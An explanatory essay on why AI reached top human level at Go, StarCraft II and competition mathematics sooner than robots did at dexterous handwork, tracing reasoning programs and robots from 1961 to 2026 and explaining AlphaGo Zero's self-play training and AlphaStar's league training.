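# Why AI advanced faster in Go, StarCraft II and competition mathematics than in robotics

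## What is being compared, and the terms needed

AI programs have overtaken the best human players of the board game Go, reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II, and moved from competition problems to open research questions in mathematics. Robots have improved over the same years, but they still struggle with handwork that a child finds easy. Brendan Tidd, a roboticist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, told Radcliffe and Green (2026) that robots are "still painfully slow and hard to work with" on jobs like brushing hair or replacing a screw.

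A game of chess contains both kinds of work. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it chose the moves and a person moved the pieces. Almost twenty years later, AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at Go, still needed a person to place its stones. The example comes from *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), an essay by Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots.

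Choosing a chess move means picking one option from a finite list. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program, AlphaZero, that starts with 4,672 possible moves, rules out the illegal ones and gives each of the others a probability. A robot that has to pick up the chess piece has no such list. Its hand must reach the right height and angle, grip firmly enough to hold the wood and avoid nearby pieces, and the piece is never in quite the same spot twice. The two-armed robot that folds laundry in *ALOE* (2026), a paper on robot training, needs 14 numbers at every step to set its motion, and a slightly wrong value can leave the gripper empty.

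Robotics has struggled most with dexterous manipulation, the skilled handling of objects with fingers or grippers. Locomotion, moving the body from place to place, has progressed more, and any explanation of why robotics has lagged should also account for this difference.

### The machine-learning terms

A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. AlphaZero's policy takes a chess position and returns a probability for each move. A laundry robot's policy takes three camera images and the state of the robot's joints, and returns the next movement of its arms. Researchers write a policy as π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o.

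A *reward* is the number that scores an attempt. AlphaZero gets +1 for winning a chess game, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The laundry robot in *ALOE* gets 0 for neatly folded clothes and a penalty for failures such as grasping several layers at once.

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to a higher score become more likely. In its standard form, the aim is to find the policy with the highest average R, where R = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T is the sum of the rewards in an attempt that runs from step 0 to step T (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π*0.6*).

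*ReCal-VLA* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) groups several attempts that begin from the same starting state, marks each one 1 for success or 0 for failure, then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. If four of eight attempts succeed, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success scores +1 and each failure −1. Training then makes the successful movements more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the batch. A system that rarely succeeds therefore needs a great many attempts before it can learn.

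*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce an expert's recorded actions, without trial and error. For robots, these recordings, called demonstrations, have often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot directly. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that the model receives the robot's state and camera images from one moment of a demonstration, such as folding a shirt, predicts the next joint angles, and is trained to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the person did. Amin and colleagues point out that a policy that only imitates can at best perform as well as its demonstrations.

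*Pretraining* is the first, broad stage of training on a large body of existing data. A language model, for example, learns to predict how passages of text continue before anyone trains it specifically on mathematics problems. The robot in *π*0.6* runs on a vision-language-action model, which is trained on robot data and turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Physical Intelligence pretrained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then had it practise individual jobs such as making espresso.

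A *simulator* is a program that computes what would happen after a given action. For Go this is almost trivial, because the program only has to place the stone and remove any captured ones. For a walking robot, the simulator must calculate forces, contacts and the behaviour of the motors, and its results are only approximate.

### Four properties inside the word "verifiable"

The usual explanation of the gap relies on the idea of a *verifiable domain*, a field of tasks in which a computer can check automatically whether an attempt succeeded. The program or rule that checks the attempt is called a *verifier*. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run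 at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions by how good they are.

All five conditions concern how an attempt is checked. Yet Wei attributes faster progress in the digital world than in the physical one to speed of iteration, which depends at least as much on how long an attempt takes as on how long it takes to mark. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, uses "verifiable" more broadly. In a passage reposted by Willison (2025), he says a task suits this kind of training if its environment is "resettable" (a new attempt can start), "efficient" (many attempts can be made) and "rewardable" (an automated process can score them).

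Arguments about games and robots often bring in a further property, that the rules are complete and known. It helps to keep all four apart:

- Automatic check: a program can decide whether an attempt succeeded, without a person looking.
- Cheap attempts: one try costs little time and money and breaks nothing, and many can run side by side.
- Instant reset: the starting position comes back at once, and exactly.
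- Known rules: a written set of rules fixes what follows from every action, so a computer can work out the result and need not estimate it.

Instant reset matters because the recipe from Chang and colleagues compares attempts that start from the same point. If the starting point changes between attempts, the comparison partly measures that change.

The table scores five tasks. The entries are judgements, and some entries for walking have two answers because practice in a simulator differs so much from practice on a physical robot.

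| Task | Automatic check | Cheap attempts | Instant reset | Known rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| StarCraft II | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, inside the game program |
| Competition problem with a numerical answer | Yes, with an answer key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quadruped (four-legged robot) walking | Yes in a simulator; harder on the robot | Yes in a simulator; no on the robot | Yes in a simulator; no on the robot | No, only approximated |
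| Folding a shirt | Mostly | No | No | No |

Go is the clearest case. AlphaZero started with perfect knowledge of the rules and trained on 21 million games of Go in 34 hours.

In StarCraft II, each player commands hundreds of units and sees only part of the map. The hidden information makes the game harder for the player, but the game program still computes every consequence. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, describe the game as mostly deterministic, with a little randomness that a researcher can control, and the program reports a win, tie or loss at the end. An AI can also get a lot of practice in a short time. DeepMind, quoted by bit-tech, reported that each agent in an early version of its StarCraft program AlphaStar played up to 200 years' worth of games in 14 days.

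Checking an answer to a competition problem means comparing two numbers, which Wei calls trivial for anyone who has the answer key. Somebody must already know the answer, though, and a lucky guess or a faulty argument that reaches the right number also passes.

Walking shows that a task can lack known rules and still allow fast, plentiful practice, provided that the simulator approximates it well enough. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal, by running thousands of simulated copies at once. A formula with nine terms scored each copy automatically, for instance on how well it followed the commanded speed, and any copy that fell was reset to a starting position. Learning to walk took under four minutes on flat ground and about twenty on uneven ground. Because the simulated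 physics was only approximate, the researchers varied the ground friction, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the robots every ten seconds, so that the policy would not depend on any one version of the simulator. The policy then worked on the real robot.

The folded shirt, in the last row of the table, is fairly easy to check. *Learning to Fold Real Garments with One Arm* (2022) scored a fold by measuring how much the shirt overlapped a target shape and by detecting wrinkles. The quality of a fold is harder to judge precisely than a win at Go. *RoboFolDeX* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle cloth and other soft objects, treats a yes-or-no result as inadequate and adds a neatness score from 0 to 5 for qualities such as flatness and edge alignment. Still, the fold can be judged as soon as the robot stops, without waiting a year or convening a panel.

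Folding a shirt differs from the other tasks in how long each attempt takes. As Tidd puts it, "One minute of data takes one minute of real time." In the *WARP-RM* (2026) trials, the robot pulls a crumpled T-shirt from a bin, flattens it, folds in the sleeves, folds it in half twice and moves it to a corner of the workspace. Human operators steering the arms took up to two minutes, and the robot is allowed four. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which also covers skirts, trousers and towels, allows five.

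The shirt then has to be messed up again before the next attempt. *ALOE* lists its reset method as "Human reset", and in *ReCal-VLA* a person lays the T-shirt out by hand before each attempt. *WARP-RM* leaves the human reset time out of its folds-per-hour figure, which is reasonable for measuring skill but overstates how fast a robot could practise. A robot can reset the shirt itself, as the one-armed robot from 2022 did by dropping its shirt six times to crumple it, but this also takes time and leaves the shirt in a different position after each reset.

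In *ReCal-VLA*, a round of 16 shirt-folding attempts takes about 40 minutes, or 24 attempts an hour. At that pace, one robot station would need roughly a century to make as many attempts as the 21 million games of Go that AlphaZero played. The comparison is a little unfair, since AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 specialised chips, each completing only about 120 games an hour, five times the station's pace. Matching the number of chips would be harder than matching their individual speed, because it would take 5,000 stations, each with a robot and someone to lay out the shirt. A robot that starts from good demonstrations does not need 21 million attempts, but how many it does need is a large part of the dispute.

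Success at the shirt task can be checked automatically nearly as well as an answer to a mathematics problem, so being "verifiable" in this narrow sense does not separate the tasks that AI mastered early from the one that still gives robots trouble. Easily repeated attempts and instant reset do separate them, and they group simulated walking with Go. Known rules instead separate both robot tasks from the others. Cloth simulators also exist, but Chang and colleagues note that simulators take work to build for each scene and do not fully match the real world. Whether they match it closely enough for cloth is a separate question.

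### What "faster progress" means

People who say that AI has progressed faster in one field than in another may mean that it has matched the best humans there, that it works in varied settings, or that people use it. A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Go programs, for example, are far better than any person, but hardly anyone needs one outside the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that AlphaStar stood above 99.8% of ranked players. That put it in the top league, but the paper does not claim that it could beat everyone there.

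Robots, by contrast, can now do a variety of physical tasks some of the time, and a few of them for hours. *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) reports folding shirts at close to human speed, measured against a person asked to copy the robot's style at a comfortable pace. The model in *π*0.6* made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. Physical Intelligence reported an average success rate of 52% on household challenges proposed by an outsider, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan, after collecting under nine hours of data for most tasks.

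The comparison here uses the first sense, how a system performs against skilled people at the same task. Use in practice is evidence about reliability, but it also depends on wages, prices and what customers will accept. Matching people is more demanding in some tasks than in others. A Go board is the same everywhere, so a program can match the best players without ever meeting a new setting. Matching people at manual tasks such as folding shirts includes handling unfamiliar objects and places, because we wouldn't say someone could fold shirts if they could fold only one shirt on one table.

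The usual explanation for the gap is that programs can generate their own attempts at games and mathematics and score them automatically, while robot hands have learned mostly from slow human demonstration. A second is that robots lack recorded experience, because, as Potter notes, there is no public stock of robot data comparable to the text on the internet. A third is that evolution had far longer to refine perception and movement than abstract reasoning, which would explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that it was easier to make computers pass adult-level reasoning tests than to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. Sceptics reply that the pattern partly reflects which tasks people chose to compare. Others attribute the gap to hardware, arguing that robot hands and their sense of touch are still too crude for the work.

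## Reasoning programs and robots from 1961 to 2026

In a study published in 1979, eight specialists rated the antibiotics chosen by MYCIN, a Stanford University computer program, slightly above those chosen by five medical-school experts. That same year, a Stanford robot called the Cart took about five hours to find its way across a room full of chairs. Both followed instructions written by people and had not learned from practice, so the gap between reasoning programs and robots is older than the training methods now used to explain it.

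| Period | Reasoning programs | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1972 | DENDRAL works out the structure of molecules | Ernst's hand puts blocks in a box; Unimate unloads a casting machine; Shakey plans and pushes blocks |
| 1973–1989 | MYCIN chooses antibiotics; XCON completes computer orders | Factory arms use two-fingered grippers; the Cart crosses a room |
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats the world chess champion | First RoboCup football tournament |
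| 2002–2015 | IBM's Watson wins the television quiz *Jeopardy!* | Vacuum cleaners, shelf carriers, the DARPA Robotics Challenge |
| 2016–2026 | AlphaGo, AlphaStar, research mathematics | Humanoids move boxes in a few warehouses |

### Blocks and written rules, 1961 to the 1980s

Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, connected a mechanical arm and hand to a computer in 1961. The hand had touch sensors but no camera, because Ernst thought machine vision was still too hard to build. Nilsson (2009), in *“Hand-Eye” Research*, quotes Ernst's account of a nine-statement program that made the hand search a table for a box, remember where it was, then find the blocks and put them in the box. The box and blocks could be anywhere on the table.

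Factories did not need that flexibility. Also in 1961, General Motors put an arm called Unimate to work at a plant in New Jersey, lifting hot castings out of a machine. Unimate repeated a stored sequence of movements, which was enough because each casting appeared in the same place. Robots were working in industry almost two decades before the first commercially important expert system, but only where people arranged everything around them.

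The Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, between 1966 and 1972. Its planning was more advanced than its physical abilities. Shakey operated in a few rooms furnished with large blocks and ramps. When told to push a block off a platform, it would look for the platform, find a ramp, push the ramp into place, roll up it and push the block off. Its designers had first drawn it with two arms, but the finished robot had none and moved things by bumping into them. Its planning program could also produce plans containing actions that Shakey could not carry out.

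While Shakey was pushing blocks, other researchers were building expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One of these, MYCIN, identified infections. A typical rule treated gram-positive staining, a round shape and growth in chains as evidence of strength 0.7 that a bacterium was a streptococcus. MYCIN searched for rules that could identify the infection, then checked their conditions one at a time, prompting the doctor for any missing facts. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, it combined them as a + b(1 − a), so extra evidence raised the combined strength without taking it past 1. Strengths of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, gave 0.82.

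The 1979 study, by Victor Yu and colleagues, covered ten cases of meningitis. The eight judges did not know which prescriptions came from the computer. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five experts. The sample was small and the margin over the best expert was thin, but MYCIN seems to have performed at specialist level on this narrow task. Hospitals never used it routinely.

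In 1965, a Stanford group began DENDRAL, a program that worked out a molecule's structure from measurements of its fragments. It listed the structures that the rules of chemical bonding allowed, then discarded those that did not fit the data. One compound with 20 carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom had 14,715,813 possible structures. The fragment data reduced these to 1,284,792, and a second kind of measurement left only the correct one.

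XCON went into use in 1980 at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers ordered computers as long lists of parts, and salespeople often left out a cable or chose components that would not fit together. XCON added what was missing and laid out the cabinets. By 1986 it had handled about 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy.

All these programs were brittle, meaning that they failed abruptly outside the situations their rules covered. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out that MYCIN would prescribe only two weeks of antibiotics for cholera. The drug would kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would have died of dehydration, which MYCIN's rules didn't cover. XCON was also hard to maintain. By 1987 it had over 6,200 rules, and Digital had to change about half of them every year as its products changed.

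### Deep Blue and robot football, 1997

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws. To pick a move, it examined its possible moves, Kasparov's possible replies, its own replies to those and so on, then scored the positions at the end of each line. It chose the move that would give it the highest score if Kasparov always made the reply that was worst for Deep Blue. With 480 purpose-built chips, it examined roughly 100 to 200 million positions a second.

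Deep Blue scored each position with a weighted sum, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, in which each f stood for a feature, such as an exposed king or a rook with a clear path, and each w for how much that feature mattered. It used about 8,000 features, and its designers set most of the weights by hand. It also had a library of openings prepared with grandmasters and statistics from about 700,000 recorded games. People supplied all of that knowledge, and the designers also took turns moving Deep Blue's pieces.

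A few years earlier, Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, had used self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, to train a backgammon program that came close to the best human players. Deep Blue reached the top of chess without self-play, which is evidence against explaining the whole gap between games and robotics by training.

A broader version of the usual explanation still holds. On this view, the important advantage is being able to test actions quickly and accurately, and learning is only one way to use it. Chess has known rules, so Deep Blue could try out billions of continuations inside the computer before choosing a move. A robot reaching for a cup could not do the same without a reliable way to calculate what its fingers would do to the cup.

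At least some of the early lead in reasoning had nothing to do with easy trial and error or automatic checks. MYCIN could not try treatments out, no known rules would let a program compute a drug's effect on an infection, and eight specialists were needed to score its advice. It helped that doctors could put much of their reasoning into words, whereas Ernst could not have interviewed anyone to find out how fingers adjust to a slipping block.

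RoboCup, an international football tournament for robots, held its first full competition in Nagoya, Japan, three months after Deep Blue's victory. Small wheeled robots played on indoor pitches, and simulated players had a separate league. The founders set a goal that by 2050 a team of autonomous humanoid robots would beat the winners of the most recent World Cup under official rules. The distant date suggests they thought football would be much harder than chess. In 2026, nearly thirty years after the first competition, RoboCup matches were still mostly between robots.

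### Robots that sold, and a test of robots that did not

The robots that spread most widely after 2000 didn't need hands. The Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner that went on sale in 2002, only has to cover a floor, and if it misses a patch it will probably pass over it the next day. It doesn't pick up objects in its way. Amazon, which bought the warehouse-robot maker Kiva in 2012, uses low wheeled machines that slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker, who picks out the item. Amazon had put a million robots into its warehouses by mid-2025.

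Dexory's robots, a newer example of the same approach, inspect warehouse stock without touching it. They drive along the aisles and scan racks up to 60 feet high, recording each pallet's location and condition. Their users include the logistics companies GXO, Maersk and DHL, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*.

Robot hands have changed little in decades. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks traces the parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that slide together and apart, to the mid-1960s and calls it still the dominant form of robot hand. He compares one that he used at Stanford in the 1970s with one that his company sold in the 2010s, and the only difference he finds is a camera. The other common type uses suction cups, and shippers have adapted by moving to soft packages that the cups can grab easily. Brooks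 wrote in 2025 that no jointed fingers were strong and durable enough for real industrial use. He has a stake in his forecast that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity, since he co-founded the company behind the Roomba and now builds wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids, but the history of the gripper does not depend on that forecast.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested a much wider set of skills in 2015. The 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant had shown the need for robots that could work in buildings made for people. In the final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, 23 teams each had an hour to get a robot through eight tasks: driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, crossing or clearing rubble, climbing stairs and one surprise task. Operators out of sight guided the robots over a connection that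 the organisers repeatedly restricted, so the robots had to manage some steps without help.

Three teams finished all eight tasks. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels at its knees. Many of the other robots fell, some while standing at a door or stepping out of the vehicle. Walking was nearly as hard for robots as handling objects a year before AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players.

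### Paid robot work in late 2026

Most working robots are still in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counted a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, including over 600,000 installed that year (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). IFR (2026) also reports that almost 250,000 professional robots for use outside manufacturing were shipped in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

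Companies are building humanoid robots for jobs that other robots cannot do. The best-documented one in paid work is Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility. At a GXO warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts plastic boxes, called totes, off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). It has moved more than 100,000 totes since 2024. Agility says Digit's skills come from a mix of conventional control, teleoperated demonstrations, reinforcement learning and simulation (Robotics & Automation News, 2025).

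Agility says Digit is about 98% accurate "while on-task" at GXO, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). If that figure refers to individual totes, Digit mishandles about one in fifty. The figure also excludes time the robot spends waiting, charging or under repair. Neither Agility nor GXO has published how many totes each robot moves in an hour or how often a person has to step in.

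The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, in *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), estimated the site's pace at 196 totes a day by dividing 100,000 totes by the roughly 510 days the site took to reach that total. According to the article, a skilled worker moves several hundred in a single shift. The estimate counts every calendar day, including the first months and any days when the robots stood idle, so it is a poor measure of Digit's speed while working. It does suggest that the site's robots together have done less work than one person could.

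Agility's accounts also suggest a small operation. The company had $1.8 million in sales in 2025 against an operating loss of $140 million, and reports 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites, according to Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. Nexithon Technologies found in Agility's filings that its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, enough to rent three or four robots for those six months at the $8,500 a month that Agility plans to charge for its next model. The number of robots is also uncertain, since Agility lists eight at the plants of the parts maker Schaeffler, while Schaeffler says it has three.

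GXO is nevertheless taking Digit to two more US warehouses (Peachey, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*, 2026). If trials succeed, it may also rent up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids from another maker, Apptronik, over four years (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Apollo reached 96% of human efficiency in tests of warehouse jobs such as gathering parts into kits, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人*, 2026), but the first large deployment is not due until late 2027. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that humanoids have not yet earned the company a clear return.

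Total humanoid sales are a poor guide to how much work the robots do. Makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count reported in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, but theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 and that only a few thousand were working. Nexithon Technologies, which reports his estimate, says customers bought most of the rest for entertainment.

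### Where robots lag and where they do not

The lag is clearest in handwork that changes from one place or object to the next. Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials. This was the company's own test, not a paid service. The result is real progress for robots that had never seen the rooms, but a human cleaner with that completion rate would not keep the job. Industry executives in China similarly say that humanoids struggle when a task departs from programmed routines (*China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*, 2026).

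In fixed factory work, robots have hardly lagged behind reasoning programs. Unimate was doing useful work before DENDRAL existed, and industrial arms now repeat many movements faster and more precisely than people can. Robots can also do factory work with soft materials. Nexithon Technologies cites Chinese sewing robots from a company called Aitu that separate pieces of fabric with 97% success, and a robot that completed 2,283 factory tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error. But separating fabric is a single operation at a prepared station, while a household robot first has to find the towel, which may be wet or tangled with a shirt.

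Walking has moved from the first group towards the second since the falls of 2015. Four-legged robots now do paid inspections of industrial plants, including on stairs, and the two-legged Digit walks as part of its job. However, Brooks considers it unsafe to stand close to today's full-sized humanoids while they walk. Agility is designing its next Digit to work more safely in spaces shared with people.

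Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions in a study published in 2023, using only its own camera and motion sensors. It flew a known track of seven gates and had to avoid touching anything, so it did not need the precise control of contact that a robot hand does. Waymo's driverless taxis also carry paying passengers. Robots can therefore do some demanding tasks in the physical world, and the difficulty is concentrated in tasks where they must handle objects that differ from one attempt to the next.

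## The case that cheap practice made the difference in Go and StarCraft II

A program that can play Go against itself never runs out of scored practice games, and its developers can get more training data by running more computers. People who attribute the gap between games and robotics to cheap practice argue that, once data is no longer scarce, skill depends mainly on how much computing power a developer can afford.

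Self-play, in which a program practices against copies of itself, also provides an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who played only against a champion would lose every game, and a program learns nothing when all its attempts get the same score. A program wins about half its games against a copy of itself, even when it plays badly.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. It had trained through self-play, but only after learning to predict the moves of human experts. Just before the match, Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that it was too soon to say whether self-play alone would have been enough. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues answered the question in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) with AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and used no human games.

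### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero stores what it learns about Go in a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. For any board position s, the network returns two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The first, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for playing at each point on the board and one for passing. The second, v, predicts the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training starts with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

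Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations. It makes 1,600 passes, and each pass follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not examined before. There the network supplies a fresh p and v. At every step on the way, the program takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average forecast from earlier passes through that move, and U is a bonus for promising moves that the search has so far neglected:

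U = k · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of earlier passes through it, ΣN is the total for all moves from that position, and k is a constant. The search therefore starts with moves that the network rates highly, then shifts to others if those moves lead to bad positions.

After the last pass, the share of passes that went through each move gives a new list of probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a game the program picks at random in proportion to π, which keeps the games varied, and after that it plays the move with the most passes. At the end, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

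l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in predicting the game's result. The second grows as the network's probabilities p differ more from the search's probabilities π. The third penalizes large weights θ, in proportion to c, to reduce overfitting to particular games.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, and forecasts v = 0.4, a mild advantage. The search finds that A loses a group of stones, so 70% of its passes go through B and 30% through A. The player chooses B but still loses. The first term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96, and the second is −(0.3 log 0.8 + 0.7 log 0.2), or about 1.19. If p matched the search's 0.3 and 0.7, the second term would fall to its minimum, 0.61.

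The network can improve by training on the search's results because the search finds better moves than the network does alone. The network computes its move probabilities, p, in a single evaluation of the position, while the search's probabilities, π, draw on 1,600 simulations of where the moves lead, with the rules determining every resulting position exactly. Training brings p closer to π, so the next search starts from better probabilities and finds better moves, which are then used for further training. The network's forecasts of the winner are trained against the actual result, z, which the rules determine regardless of the forecast.

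Even at the end of training, the network still had a far stronger player to copy, which was the same network using search. The fully trained network was rated 3,055 when it played its first choice without searching, and 5,185 with search. On the paper's Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

All of this depends on known rules, to work out positions during the search and to score the game. Even in Go, the rules that people use leave the score unclear if a game stops before the borders between territories are firm, so the researchers trained with a version that a computer can apply to any final position.

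### What the practice amounted to

AlphaGo Zero's first training run produced 4.9 million games in about three days. A person playing ten one-hour games a day would need around 1,300 years to play that many. Each move took about 0.4 seconds. If a typical game had 200 moves, it lasted 80 seconds, and some 1,500 games must have been in progress at once.

The number of games understates how much the program practiced, because it also tried out moves during each search. At 1,600 simulations per move, a 200-move game takes 320,000 simulations, and the whole training run took more than 1.5 trillion.

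After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 in a match. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day nearly 8,000 years. The larger network beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

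The 100–0 score exaggerates the effect of practice, since AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes were worth about 600 rating points each. They also trained a second network with the same new design to predict human moves, using games from an online Go server. This network was stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting what people would play, getting 60.4% of moves right. But the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the cheap-practice view, because the two networks differed mainly in what they learned from.

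AlphaZero followed within months and showed that the method worked beyond Go. DeepMind used one learning method and one type of network for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and supplied only the rules of each. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. Stockfish, like Deep Blue, scored positions with features that people had designed. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero also won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

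### Turning computing power into skill

Research on smaller games gives more exact support for the claim that developers can increase skill by using more computing power. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained AlphaZero programs on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Ratings rose with the logarithm of training compute, the total number of calculations used in training: r = a + b log C, where r is the rating and C is the compute. Each doubling of C therefore adds the same number of rating points, and b stayed constant across board sizes. Jones could calculate how much compute a program needed to reach a given strength on a board of a given size.

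Jones warned that such regularity might occur only because Hex's rules are simple. Neumann and Gros then found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago (*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, 2022), and it held until the programs played perfectly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that a developer can use these curves to plan a budget before training starts.

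These games are much smaller than Go, and the rule also means that if equal gains each take one doubling of compute, each gain needs twice as much added compute as the one before. Still, the evidence from Go fits. Brundage noted that extra hardware alone raised the 2015 AlphaGo's rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level. AlphaGo used that hardware to choose moves during games, not to train, but Jones found that more compute for one can make up for less for the other at a predictable rate.

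A company that trains robots on physical attempts, such as folding shirts, cannot increase the number of attempts by adding a second data centre.

### AlphaStar and the harder case of StarCraft II

Like Go, StarCraft II has an automatic score and an exact simulator, but it is otherwise much harder for an AI to learn. Players see enemy units only when their own units are near enough. At each step, AlphaStar chooses a type of action, which units should carry it out, where they should aim and when to act next. That makes about 10²⁶ possible choices, compared with 362 in Go. A game lasts roughly ten minutes, takes thousands of actions and is scored only at the end.

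AlphaStar did not use tree search, which is hard to run when part of the position is hidden. It therefore had no stronger version of itself to copy move by move, and a win or loss gave little information about which of several thousand actions mattered.

In StarCraft II, DeepMind began with imitation instead. Vinyals and colleagues trained a network to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. This network alone ranked above 84% of players on the game's official server.

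Human games also guided the practice that followed. Each agent (a program in training) started as a copy of the imitator and was penalized whenever its action probabilities drifted from the imitator's. In some games it also earned extra reward for following an opening taken from a human game, such as the order of the first 20 units and buildings. The paper gives an example of why this helps. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it builds aircraft and uses them badly. To discover that aircraft can be good, it would have to happen on a precise sequence of actions, over thousands of steps, that builds them and uses them well. Agents that start from human play can already play both styles.

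Ordinary self-play has a further weakness in StarCraft, because strategies can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that improves against its latest self may lose the ability to beat an older one. DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents and kept frozen copies of earlier versions as opponents. The main agents, one for each of the game's three races, had to learn to beat every other agent. Other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses. Three trained only against the main agents, and six looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

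Main agents played half their games against past members of the league, most often the ones they found hardest to beat. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, its chance of being matched with that opponent is proportional to (1 − x)ᵏ, where a larger k favours hard opponents more strongly. With k = 2, an agent would play 25 times as often against an opponent it beats half the time as against one it beats 90% of the time, and would never play one it always beats.

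In smaller tests, plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, nearly the same as the 1,540 for the mixture with past opponents. But it led to more forgetting, with an average win rate of 46% against the past version that was hardest to beat, compared with 71% for the mixture. Adding both types of exploiter raised the main agents' rating to 1,824.

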